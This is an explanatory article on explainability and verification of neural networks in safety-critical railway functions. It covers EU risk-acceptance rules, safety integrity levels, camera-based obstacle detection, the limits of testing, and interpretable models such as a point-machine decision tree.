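# Explainability and verification of AI in safety-critical rail and other transport

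## How railways prove safety and what explainability means

Trains stop slowly and cannot steer, so railways rely heavily on technical systems that keep trains apart, enforce speed limits and lock the switches ahead of each train. Before one of these safety functions enters service, its developer must specify what it has to do, show that it does it, and keep records that let an outsider trace each hazard to the measure against it. Neural networks, a form of artificial intelligence (AI), fit this procedure badly because their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Explainability means that people can understand the important factors behind an AI system's results, and verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Much of the debate about AI in rail, aviation and road transport concerns whether a system can be verified without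 being explainable.

In *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022) write that AI is hard to explain and that this clashes with the railway ideal of "fully controllable and verifiable system behaviour". Nine of the ten authors worked at universities or research institutes in Europe and Singapore, and the tenth worked at the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility. They were writing for specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a design obeys its specification. Their paper sets out a research programme, and they present this claim as a premise, with no experiment to support it.

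Part of that programme concerns the proving tools themselves. A model checker is a program that searches the possible states of a design for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample that an engineer can inspect. If it finds none, it returns only a "yes", and the tool is complicated and may have bugs of its own. Seisenberger and colleagues wanted such tools to produce a certificate with every "yes", which a much simpler program, itself proved correct, could then check. They also wanted the certificate turned into an argument that a safety authority can read, such as an account of why a particular dangerous scenario cannot happen. They asked for a complete formal model of ERTMS/ETCS Level 3, the European signalling design in which trains report their own positions by radio and the protected space moves along with them. Finally, they wanted formal methods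 extended to components that contain AI, where outputs are probabilistic and behaviour depends on training data. They noted that today's European rail standards do not, in general, allow AI-based systems to be certified.

### How a safety function gains approval

In the European Union, approval starts when an organisation such as a train operator, infrastructure manager or manufacturer proposes a change to the railway. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) makes this "proposer" responsible for the risk assessment. The proposer first decides whether the change is significant, based on the worst credible consequence of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, and how hard it would be to monitor or undo. It would be hard to justify classifying a neural network in a safety function as insignificant.

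For a significant change the proposer defines the system and its boundaries, then searches for every reasonably foreseeable hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to an accident. Each one goes into a hazard record, together with its origin, the measures against it and the organisation that has to control it. The proposer must then show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable, and has three ways of doing so:

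- Apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that the rail sector widely recognises for controlling that hazard. If the rules fit the hazard and the proposer follows them, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis.
- Compare the system with a reference system, one that has already proved acceptably safe in use and has similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings.
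- Estimate the risk explicitly, by working out how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

The proposer chooses the method, and the assessor may not impose one. Explicit estimation is compulsory only where the other two methods leave a hazard uncovered. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note by staff of EPSF, the French rail safety authority, observes that disruptive innovations are usually in this situation because they have neither established rules nor a comparable predecessor.

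The Commission set two numerical design targets for failures of electronic functions. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the function fails at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. "Directly" means that no further failure has to occur. If an outside barrier could also prevent the accident, a less demanding target can suffice, provided the proposer demonstrates the same level of safety.

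Meeting the target failure frequency is only part of proving safety. A frequency describes failures from wear, such as those of an ageing relay, much better than failures from design mistakes, which are present from the first day but cause failures only in certain circumstances. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. The proposer has to control such failures through development and quality processes as strict as the target demands. A neural network that missed people in dark clothing whenever it was dusk would be failing systematically.

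A higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires both a lower tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure, and stricter rules for development. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates below for rail. All seven authors work at the train manufacturer Alstom. The last column converts the rates into years of continuous operation.

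| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and function | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

The Alstom paper gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking (the logic that prevents conflicting routes) and speed profile control are SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3.

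The detailed rules come from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. EN 50126 covers the railway system as a whole. Its first part sets out a life-cycle process for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and its second part sets out a method for the safety work. EN 50716, from 2023, governs software development. EN 50129 governs safety-related electronic systems for signalling, including their hardware, and the evidence a developer must present for their acceptance. A new edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), has a publication date of 14 May 2026 and replaces the 2018 text. The main changes CENELEC announced in the draft concern matters such as the reuse of existing systems, software tools, cybersecurity and electrical insulation, but not machine learning.

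The central document under EN 50129 is the safety case, which CENELEC defines as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. It has a prescribed structure centred on a technical safety report. An independent assessment body then examines how the proposer carried out the risk process and what resulted, and writes a safety assessment report. If the proposer disagrees with the report, it must justify and document the disagreement. Finally, the proposer signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under acceptable control, which the national safety authority considers when deciding on authorisation. The authority can ask for more checks only if it first demonstrates a substantial safety risk.

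Two features of this procedure matter for AI. First, the authorisation covers a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, as EPSF stresses, so a learning component gets no separate permit and any evidence about a network must fit into the safety argument for the train. Second, the assessor must gain "a thorough understanding of the significant change" from the proposer's documents. It is hard to see how a file of several million network parameters, though it counts as documentation, could give anyone that understanding.

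### Why a driverless train needs machine perception

Engineers describe train automation by grades of automation (GoA), which the international standard IEC 62267 defines for urban railways. At GoA 0, a driver drives by sight, with no automatic protection. At GoA 1, the driver still does all the driving, but with automatic train protection. At GoA 2, software accelerates and brakes the train, while a driver watches the line and can take over at any time. A GoA 3 train has no driver, but an attendant on board handles the doors and emergencies. A GoA 4 train has no staff on board.

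Metros have run without drivers at GoA 4 for decades, and some mining railways in uninhabited areas also do so, because few people or objects ever get onto their tracks. An ordinary main line has level crossings, trees, deer and trespassers, and signalling equipment detects trains but not obstacles such as fallen trees. At GoA 2 the driver largely fills this gap, because operating rules require the driver to watch for people, animals and objects on the line and for damaged equipment beside it. Without a driver, a technical system has to do this.

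The leading candidate is a camera with a neural network, since nobody knows how to write explicit rules for what a person looks like in every posture, coat and light. Using a neural network creates a certification problem. Seisenberger and colleagues noted that conventional train control subsystems for GoA 4 on open lines can be certified under existing standards, while some of the AI-based ones cannot. Four years later, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reported that railways still used AI only in applications that are not safety-critical.

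EPSF worked through a simplified version of such a system. A camera at the front of a driverless train films the track, and a network classifies each image as "no obstacle", "human", "animal", "tree", "rock" or "smoke". If the output is "no obstacle", the train continues as before. If it is "human", "animal", "tree" or "rock", the train applies the emergency brakes. If it is "smoke", the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a train that stopped next to it.

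If the network labels a rock as a tree, the train still brakes and no harm follows. The dangerous errors are reporting "no obstacle" when someone is on the track and "smoke" when the object is solid, because the train keeps moving in both cases. The safety argument therefore needs separate figures for these two errors, since overall accuracy is little guide to either. The figures hold only within a stated scope of use, called the operational design domain. EPSF would have the applicant specify its maximum speed, light conditions, and limits for snow and fog.

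Two of the three ways of accepting a risk are of little help for this camera. EPSF found no requirements on machine learning in the French interoperability specifications or national rules as of 2023, so codes of practice were of little use. The driver is the obvious predecessor and performs a similar function, but has such different interfaces that it fits the conditions for a reference system poorly. That leaves explicit estimation and, for direct failures, the numerical targets. The choice of target is also open to argument. A missed pedestrian suggests a critical accident and a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, while a missed rockfall in front of a full express train suggests a catastrophic accident and a target of 10⁻⁹. The Commission's rule is to use the most credible unsafe consequence, but proposers could reasonably disagree about what that is.

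### How engineers train the network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, with many adjustable values called parameters or weights. To train the camera network, engineers collect images of track, and people label each one, for example as "human" or "no obstacle". The network computes an output for an image, and the training program compares this output with the label. In a procedure called backpropagation, the program then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the engineers stop training, fix the weights, and measure the network's performance on test images they kept out of training.

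The labels may be wrong. Machine-learning practitioners call them the "ground truth", but the international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) notes that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real world. If the people who labelled the images missed a child half hidden by a signal post, training rewards the network for missing the child too.

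EPSF compares trained networks with conventional software, in which people write the rules and the result is as expected if those rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. With a trained network, the computer can execute every operation correctly and still produce the wrong answer, because the answer depends on parameter values that no person chose. The developer therefore has to show that the training was sound, a step that conventional rail software does not require.

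### Explainability and the terms around it

ISO/IEC 22989 also supplies the usual definition of explainability. As Lefebvre Renard and colleagues quote it, an AI system is explainable if it can express the main factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand". Three years later, the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) moved the emphasis to the recipient, with a definition in which explainability "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Under this wording, the same camera network could be explainable to its designers but not to an accident investigator.

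The 2025 text also distinguishes between two things an explanation may express: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what actually affected it. Suppose the network outputs "human" for an image. "The figure has a head and two legs" justifies that output, but it is a rationale only if the head and legs affected the computation. The network may have responded to an orange jacket instead. Both kinds count as explanations under ISO/IEC's definition, so an assessor who receives one should ask which kind it is.

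Interpretability has no settled meaning. Some researchers use the word for what others call explainability. ISO/IEC declined to separate the two in general, but it did define intrinsic interpretability as the property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A short list of rules has this property, but a model with millions of parameters usually lacks it, even when anyone can read every number. "Black box" can mean either a model whose insides people may not see or one whose insides they can see but not follow. The camera network is a black box in the second sense, an opaque model, even if its manufacturer shares all the files. A post-hoc explanation is one built by analysing such a model after training.

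Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation describes how a model arrived at a single output, and a global explanation describes how it determines its outputs in general. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate both with trains. For a network that classified a photograph as a train, the local explanation is a coloured overlay marking the wheel assembly as the part of the image that most influenced the classification. For a model that predicts whether a passenger prefers an express or a stopping train, a global explanation ranks nine features and shows, among other things, that a longer trip raises the predicted chance that the passenger prefers the express.

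Transparency means that the makers give stakeholders appropriate information about the system, including its limitations, data sources and labelling rules. In safety engineering, traceability is the unbroken link from a hazard to a requirement, then to a part of the design, and then to a test. The hazard record is one tool for maintaining this link. These properties, and two others that people often confuse with explainability, each concern a separate question about the camera system.

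| Property | Question about the camera system |
|---|---|
| Local explanation | Why did the network output "no obstacle" for this image? |
| Global explanation | What in an image generally moves the output towards "human"? |
| Intrinsic interpretability | Can an engineer read the model itself and follow how it decides? |
| Transparency | Have the makers disclosed the training images, the labelling rules and the known weaknesses? |
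| Traceability | Which hazard does this test address, and which part of the design does it exercise? |
| Predictability | What will the output be for a person in a white coat in falling snow? |
| Controllability | Can a person or a device outside the network stop the train when the output is wrong? |

ISO/IEC (2022) covers controllability, explainability, predictability and transparency in separate clauses, and the camera example shows why they are distinct. Suppose engineers attach a tool that produces a flawless local explanation for every image. After a collision, investigators could learn that the network gave most weight to a patch of glare on the left rail, but they would be no better able to predict what it will do in fog the next day. If the network instead stays wholly opaque but a separate radar can apply the brakes whenever something solid lies ahead, the train becomes more controllable,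 although the network is still inexplicable. Repeatability is also distinct from explainability. A network with fixed weights, run on the same hardware, should return the same output each time an investigator replays the same recorded image, but the replay gives no reason for that output. EPSF asks for both replay and local explanation.

Seisenberger and colleagues move directly from explainability to controllable and verifiable behaviour. This inference holds for conventional rail software, because an engineer who can read the rules can also work out what the program will do with an untried input. The same is true of a short decision tree or any other model simple enough to read. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque network does not necessarily let an engineer make such predictions, because it describes outputs the network has already produced, and the safety case must cover images that no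 camera has yet taken.

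## Why trained networks resist ordinary verification

An interlocking has to be safe even in situations that nobody has observed. Engineers can prove properties that hold in all of them because the interlocking follows written rules about a limited number of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stretch of track is free of trains. A network that detects people in camera images has no such rules, and its inputs are millions of pixel values. Its opacity is one reason it is hard to verify, but some obstacles would remain even if engineers understood it completely.

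### Checking an interlocking

When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking first checks that no other route has reserved the same track or switches. It then moves the switches, confirms that they have moved, and turns the signal at the start of the route green. Engineers write the rules for each station by hand in a file called the application data. A missing condition for a green light is easy to find in a review or a simulation, but mistakes that only matter when several route requests coincide are much harder to find because the number of combinations grows quickly.

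Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, checked the application data for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. Their software translated the data into a form that a model checker could search, and added two simulated trains. They based the train movements on the track layout, not on the application data, so that an error in the data could not also distort the test. They wrote 132 rules that had to hold in every state, such as that two trains must never occupy the same position and that a switch must never move while a train is on it. The model checker tested all 132 in under fifteen minutes. When the researchers planted errors in the data, including one that allowed a switch to move under a running train, the model checker detected the violations and returned the sequence of events that led to them.

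Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, shows how a violated rule leads back to a specific mistake. His rule for a small track layout is that a green signal must lead into a safe route:

∀s (proceed(s) → ∃r (entry(s, r) ∧ safe(r)))

The safety requirement is that every signal showing "proceed" has a safe route that begins at it. A route is safe if the interlocking has reserved it, its switches are in the right positions, no train occupies it, and no other reserved route overlaps it. Eriksson removed signal 21's check that track 1 is free. A solver then found a counterexample in which signal 21 was green, the switch led to track 1, and a train was standing there. His method traced the failure through the definitions, from "the route is not safe" to "track 1 is occupied" to the input that the logic no longer checked. It also produced branches that were true but irrelevant, so an engineer still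 had to pick out the cause.

In their proofs, Busard and colleagues assumed that trains obey signals, and they left out speed and level crossings. A follow-up paper, *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016), reports that the model checker could not finish larger stations in reasonable time, so the researchers split a station into parts and verified each one. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) describes proofs that hold for every configuration of a control system at once, with railway signal logic among its test cases. Researchers could make this progress on the problem of size because the systems had explicit rules to work with.

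### The missing specification

The matching rule for a person detector would be "if a person is on the track, output 'human'". To check it the way Eriksson checked his signal, engineers would have to define "a person is on the track" in terms of the network's inputs. In the interlocking, "track 1 is occupied" is a single input from a device on the track. The detector's inputs are pixel values from a camera, so the definition would have to be a formula over those values. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train a network.

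Trained networks are hard to verify partly because their tasks are hard to specify. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried to define "pedestrian". They were engineers and researchers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. A dictionary gave "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. "Person" led to "human", and each new definition relied on another word that needed defining. They acknowledge that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, but it matters most when the concept is far removed from the available data, as "pedestrian" is from pixels. They suggest treating the training images as part of the specification. This helps, but the images specify the right answer only for themselves, and training on them can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for.

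Engineers can still verify the parts around the network. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automatic braking system for cars with a learned pedestrian detector and a rule-based controller that brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The controller resembles an interlocking, and engineers could prove that it always brakes when it should if the detector's reports are correct. To extend that proof to the whole car, they would need to know how wrong the reports can be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that widely used perception networks, such as the object detector YOLO, come without any specification of their errors.

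### Tracing requirements and covering the code

In Eriksson's example, the requirement that track 1 be free corresponds to one term in the logic for signal 21, and a tester can switch that term on and off. Requirements for a trained detector can be traced only to the detector as a whole. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how developers derive requirements for a pedestrian detector from those for the whole vehicle. No group of weights in the detector implements "detect people in dark clothing", because training adjusts every weight to reduce the error over all the images, and the same weight may affect the outputs for dark coats, tree trunks and shadows.

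Aviation has the same problem. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft, and one problem listed in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is that the detailed design a machine produces "is not directly traceable to functional needs". An assessor therefore cannot find the part of the network that meets a given requirement, or identify a part that serves no requirement and might do something unwanted.

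Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed, so a line that no test has reached indicates a gap in testing. In a neural network, almost every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore doesn't show what the network has learned.

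Researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, as a better measure, but it turned out to be nearly as easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports reaching 100% with two images on a small network that reads handwritten digits. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares several finer measures with the number of faults that test sets exposed, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), one prominent later proposal does not qualify as a coverage criterion because its values have no upper bound, so a tester could never tell when coverage was complete.

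### Too many images, and small changes that matter

The logic for Eriksson's signal 21 refers to eleven yes-or-no facts, so there are at most 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations to consider, whatever is happening elsewhere on the layout. A full high-definition colour image has about 6.2 million brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 15 million digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, but nobody can specify exactly which ones a train might encounter.

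A system can sometimes be verified even when it has far too many cases to test one by one. Model checkers cope with the interlockings of big stations by handling large groups of states together. Written rules make this grouping possible, because a fact that a rule does not mention cannot affect it. For images, Delseny and colleagues found such groups extremely difficult to define. Testers can sample images instead, but rail demands such low failure rates that the sample must be very large. Each sampled image also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. A simulator can supply this automatically, because the position of any person in the scene is already recorded, but somebody then has to show that the simulated images are realistic enough.

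A tester might hope that a correct output for one image vouches for all the images that look the same. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to change the output, show that it does not. Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, and let r be a change to its pixels. As Delseny and colleagues define it, the network is locally robust around x if

f(x + r) = f(x) for every r with ‖r‖ < ε

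where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and ε is a chosen limit. An adversarial example is an altered image within the limit for which the equation fails. One of their illustrations is a photograph that a network classifies as an ostrich after the addition of noise too faint for a person to notice.

Such changes work because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. Shifting each pixel by an invisible amount can change the total a lot if all the shifts push it in the same direction. An attacker who has the weights can calculate that direction with the training procedure, adjusting the image instead of the weights. Attackers who can only observe the outputs have also succeeded. By 2021, according to Delseny and colleagues, new attacks had broken every published defence within weeks.

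Adversarial examples show that a passed test gives little assurance beyond the tested image, though they do not show that a detector will fail often in service, because ordinary camera noise rarely forms such harmful patterns. A robustness certificate can extend the assurance to nearby images by proving that no pixel change below a set limit alters the output. But pixel distance is a poor measure of visual similarity. Tilting the camera by half a degree changes a large share of the pixel values, even though the scene looks almost the same to a person.

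### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Training shapes a network's outputs for images like those in the training set. It does not control the outputs for very different images, known as out-of-distribution inputs, but the network still returns an answer for them. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on pedestrian crossings, mentions a detection algorithm that ignored a skateboard because it moved faster than the pedestrians in the training data. On a railway, EPSF expects unfamiliar inputs to arise over time as sensors age, as a train gets a windscreen of a different colour, or as the infrastructure manager installs new signal gantries.

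Trained networks can lose accuracy even on ordinary inputs. Delseny and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of leading networks fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop. An interlocking can also become outdated if someone rebuilds the station without updating its data, but a rebuilt station is hard to overlook. A railway could more easily miss a change that affects a network's inputs, such as passengers wearing different winter coats.

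Correcting the network by collecting the missing images and retraining it can alter every weight, and Delseny and colleagues stress that a network's behaviour depends on the combined effect of all its weights. A network retrained to recognise new gantries could therefore start to misread old ones, or signals in fog. By contrast, an engineer who restores Eriksson's deleted condition to an interlocking changes the logic of one signal and can rerun the whole proof. A short round of retraining may change very little in practice, but this is difficult to prove because repeating the old tests checks only the old test images.

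EPSF says developers should stop all learning before the train enters service. This also weakens the common complaint that neural networks are non-deterministic. EUROCAE's WG-114, the working group behind the aviation guidance, refers on its web page to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a trained network breaks the assumption in aviation's software standard that the same input always produces the same output.

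Training a neural network usually involves chance. It starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs produce two different networks. Once the weights are fixed, the network's output is mostly repeatable. Replaying an image that scored 0.93 for "human" should produce 0.93 again, even though the score may look like a probability. Hardware can cause small differences, because processors that add numbers in a varying order can round slightly differently, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of discrepancies between the computers used for training and those on board. They also write that the outputs of such networks are "neither random nor unpredictable". They are right that the outputs are not random, but the only dependable way to predict the output for an untried image is to run the network.

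Calling the problem randomness can lead engineers to the wrong remedy. For example, having three identical copies of a network vote on each image protects against a faulty processor but not against a learned mistake, because all three copies will make it.

### Three sources of error in reading a signal

EPSF breaks down the errors of a learned component using the example of a camera that reads trackside signals. Among all the images the camera could take within its scope of use, a correct boundary separates those showing a "path clear" signal from the rest. Training produces another boundary, and the network is wrong wherever the two differ. The dangerous errors occur when it classifies images of other signals as clear. EPSF gives three reasons why the boundaries may differ.

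The developer may have chosen a kind of model that cannot fit the true boundary. A model that only measured the amount of green light in the upper half of the image could not tell a signal from a green shop sign, however many examples it was trained on. A larger network can fit a more intricate boundary, but it generally needs more data to place that boundary correctly.

The second cause is training data that does not represent the conditions on the line. If nearly all the clear signals in the data were on straight track in daylight, the boundary for curves at night would depend largely on chance. On a curve, the signal for the neighbouring track may appear exactly where the train's own signal normally appears. EPSF asks applicants to demonstrate that their data is representative. Delseny and colleagues doubt that this is strictly possible, since nobody can show that a sample represents a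 population whose make-up is unknown.

Training may also fall short of the best result that the model and data allow. It changes the weights in small steps, so it can settle at values where every small step makes the result worse, even though a much better combination exists elsewhere. A network that reads signals could end up using only the colour of the light, when different weights would also have taken account of the light's position on the post.

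Delseny and colleagues use the standard names approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Let f be the true classification, h* the best function the chosen kind of model can express, ĥ the best one obtainable from the training data, and h′ the one that training actually found. If d measures the distance between two functions, then

d(f, h′) ≤ d(f, h*) + d(h*, ĥ) + d(ĥ, h′)

The three terms on the right correspond to EPSF's three causes. The formula shows developers where to look for improvements, but they cannot use it to calculate a number for the safety case, because f, h* and ĥ are all unknown. EPSF calls the breakdown theoretical for this reason, and asks whether certification requires proof that training reached the optimum. It probably should not, because passengers are exposed to the total error, and a network from imperfect training is acceptable if that total is small enough.

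Reading a signal is also an easier case than detecting a person. The railway defines what "clear" means, and the interlocking determines when a signal shows it, so developers could take the correct labels from signalling records. People can disagree about exactly what counts as a "person".

### What perfect understanding would change

If researchers could turn any network into a readable program that computes exactly the same outputs, the network would no longer be opaque. This would affect some obstacles to verification much more than others.

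| Obstacle | With a fully understood network |
|---|---|
| No complete specification | Remains. Engineers would know what the network does, but would have no definition of "person" to compare it with. |
| No line from requirements to weights | Mostly disappears, for those requirements that somebody has managed to write down. |
| Uninformative code coverage | Disappears. Testers could exercise each part of the readable program. |
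| Too many possible images | Shrinks. Engineers could group images that lead to the same computation. |
| Small changes that flip the output | Remains as a defect, but engineers could find out where it occurs and correct it. |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Shrinks. Engineers could work out the output for any image they thought of, but not what will turn up on the line. |
| Retraining | Shrinks. Engineers could compare the old and new versions, but would have to do so every time. |

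Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, draw a similar distinction in their work on a driverless regional train. They identify two causes of the gap between what developers intend and what they specify. One is that nobody sets the network's parameters directly and people cannot follow the resulting decisions. The other is that the train's surroundings are too complex to describe in sufficient detail. Better explanations could reduce the first cause but not the second.

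The missing specification rules out the ordinary way to approve a technical component, which is to compare its behaviour with a complete written requirement. It does not rule out every kind of approval. Train drivers have no formula for "person" either, but railways accept them under a separate system of detailed rules and a three-year safety cycle for staff.

The reverse case, an opaque network with a clear specification, already exists in aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The network's weights are no easier to read than those of a camera network, but engineers can use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test input. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed with Collins on a way to show that the function complies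 with its rules, without needing the network to be readable. However, the function is advisory and has a low safety classification, so it is much less critical than automatic braking.

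## The case for keeping opaque models out of safety functions

Rail engineers could avoid the problem of opaque models by not using them. On the strictest view, every model in a safety function should be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to read directly.

The best-known argument for this view comes from outside transport. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had worked on predicting crime, illness and power failures.

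### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin objected to training an opaque model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original exactly, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the original somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of outputs is wrong about the other 10%, and its user cannot tell which outputs those are.

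An explanation model can match the original model's outputs and still misrepresent how it reached them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in American data, so an explanation model based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the original never used race. On a railway, an explanation might attribute a fault detector's alarms to cold weather when the detector used only motor current, which tends to rise in the cold.

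Rudin's conclusion that "Explanations must be wrong" is too strong, because a simplified account can leave things out without being false, as a map does. But an omission matters more in a safety case than in most other places, because the part left out may contain the dangerous behaviour. Rudin also argues that people who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the model, but they might have other grounds for trusting it, such as a proof or a long test record. The case for excluding opaque models altogether therefore also requires that these other kinds of evidence fall short.

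Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for structured data, meaning tables of measurements that each have a clear meaning. If she is right, excluding opaque models from safety functions that use such data would sacrifice little accuracy. In a project to predict power-grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved performance more than the choice of algorithm did. Rudin also reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use.

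COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A train function that combines 130 sensor readings would have a similar weakness.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rail. They note that SHAP, a popular method for ranking a model's inputs by importance, is likely to misrepresent the model when its inputs are correlated, as they often are. For now, they write, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is "to use a model interpretable by design". Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they work for a train manufacturer and want railways to use more AI. Their precedent, a 1991 expert system for interlocking, is less persuasive. Expert systems typically apply rules that people wrote, so it provides little evidence about readable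 models learned from data.

### Models that a person can read

A decision tree is a series of questions about the inputs, in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. To train one, a program tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the labelled examples, and repeats this within each resulting group.

A rule list has the form "if A, then X; otherwise, if B, then Y; otherwise Z". The three-rule list for re-arrests came from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the list that minimises

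(share of training examples classified wrongly) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is a penalty that the developer sets to keep the list short. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same conditions scores better. EPSF asked whether certification requires proof that training reached the optimum, and here such a proof is possible, though only for the training data and conditions that the developer supplied.

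An additive model calculates a score by adding up one contribution from each input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that an assessor can inspect on a graph. Developers can constrain a curve never to fall, for example so that a higher motor current never lowers the fault score. The weakness of additive models is that one input's effect on the score cannot depend on another's value unless the developer adds a joint term for that pair.

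Seisenberger and colleagues describe a different use of decision trees, for driving trains under moving-block signalling. A tool called Uppaal Stratego models driving as a game between the train and its surroundings. It computes a strategy that keeps the train safe whatever the surroundings do, then optimises the driving within those limits. These controllers tend to be very large because they list individual situations instead of giving general conditions. One branch of a decision tree could replace thousands of entries, such as "if the gap exceeds 2,000 metres and the speed is below 20 metres per second, accelerate".

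Such a tree avoids the basic machine learning problem of having to generalise from a sample. The strategy already contains an action for every situation in the game, so a program can check the tree against all of them. The guarantee still depends on whether the game describes real trains and brakes correctly. Seisenberger and colleagues also consider certifying the tools that compute strategies an open problem.

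### Checking a point-machine tree branch by branch

A point machine is the motor unit that moves the rails of a switch. Suppose engineers want a small model to decide after each movement whether trains may use the switch. The model receives the duration of the movement, the peak motor current, and a signal from electrical contacts that close when the rails reach their end position. All figures in this example are invented.

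The engineers have records of 100 movements in which the contacts closed, and labelled 85 of them normal and 15 faulty. The training program uses the Gini impurity, 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label, to measure how mixed a group is. For the whole set this is 1 − 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.255. The program then tries the question "Did the movement take more than 6 seconds?" The 80 faster movements are all normal, so their impurity is 0. The 20 slower ones include 5 normal and 15 faulty, so their impurity is 1 − 0.25² − 0.75² = 0.375. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. If no other question produces a lower figure, the program keeps this one. It then finds that a peak current of 8 amperes separates the normal from the faulty movements in the slower group.

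The engineers put the existing rule about the contacts at the top of the tree, which then has four branches. An assessor can check all four.

| Branch | Output | Assessor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts open | Blocked | Correct for every duration and current. |
| Contacts closed, 6 seconds or less | Usable | Unsafe: there is no lower limit on the duration. |
| Contacts closed, more than 6 seconds, 8 amperes or less | Usable | Acceptable if engineers can show that an obstruction always raises the current above 8 amperes. |
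| Contacts closed, more than 6 seconds, more than 8 amperes | Blocked | A mistake here delays trains but endangers nobody. |

The second branch would accept a movement that took no time. This could happen if the contacts had welded shut and the motor had failed, so that the contacts indicated success although the rails never moved. The training records contained no such case. Test records from the same source would probably not contain one either, so the tree could have scored 100% in testing. An assessor who knows how a point machine works finds the mistake by reading the branch.

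The repair is to block the switch after any movement shorter than 2 seconds. This changes the output only for those movements, which retraining a network could not guarantee. The tester can then run one case for each of the five branches, plus cases just above and below 2 seconds, 6 seconds and 8 amperes.

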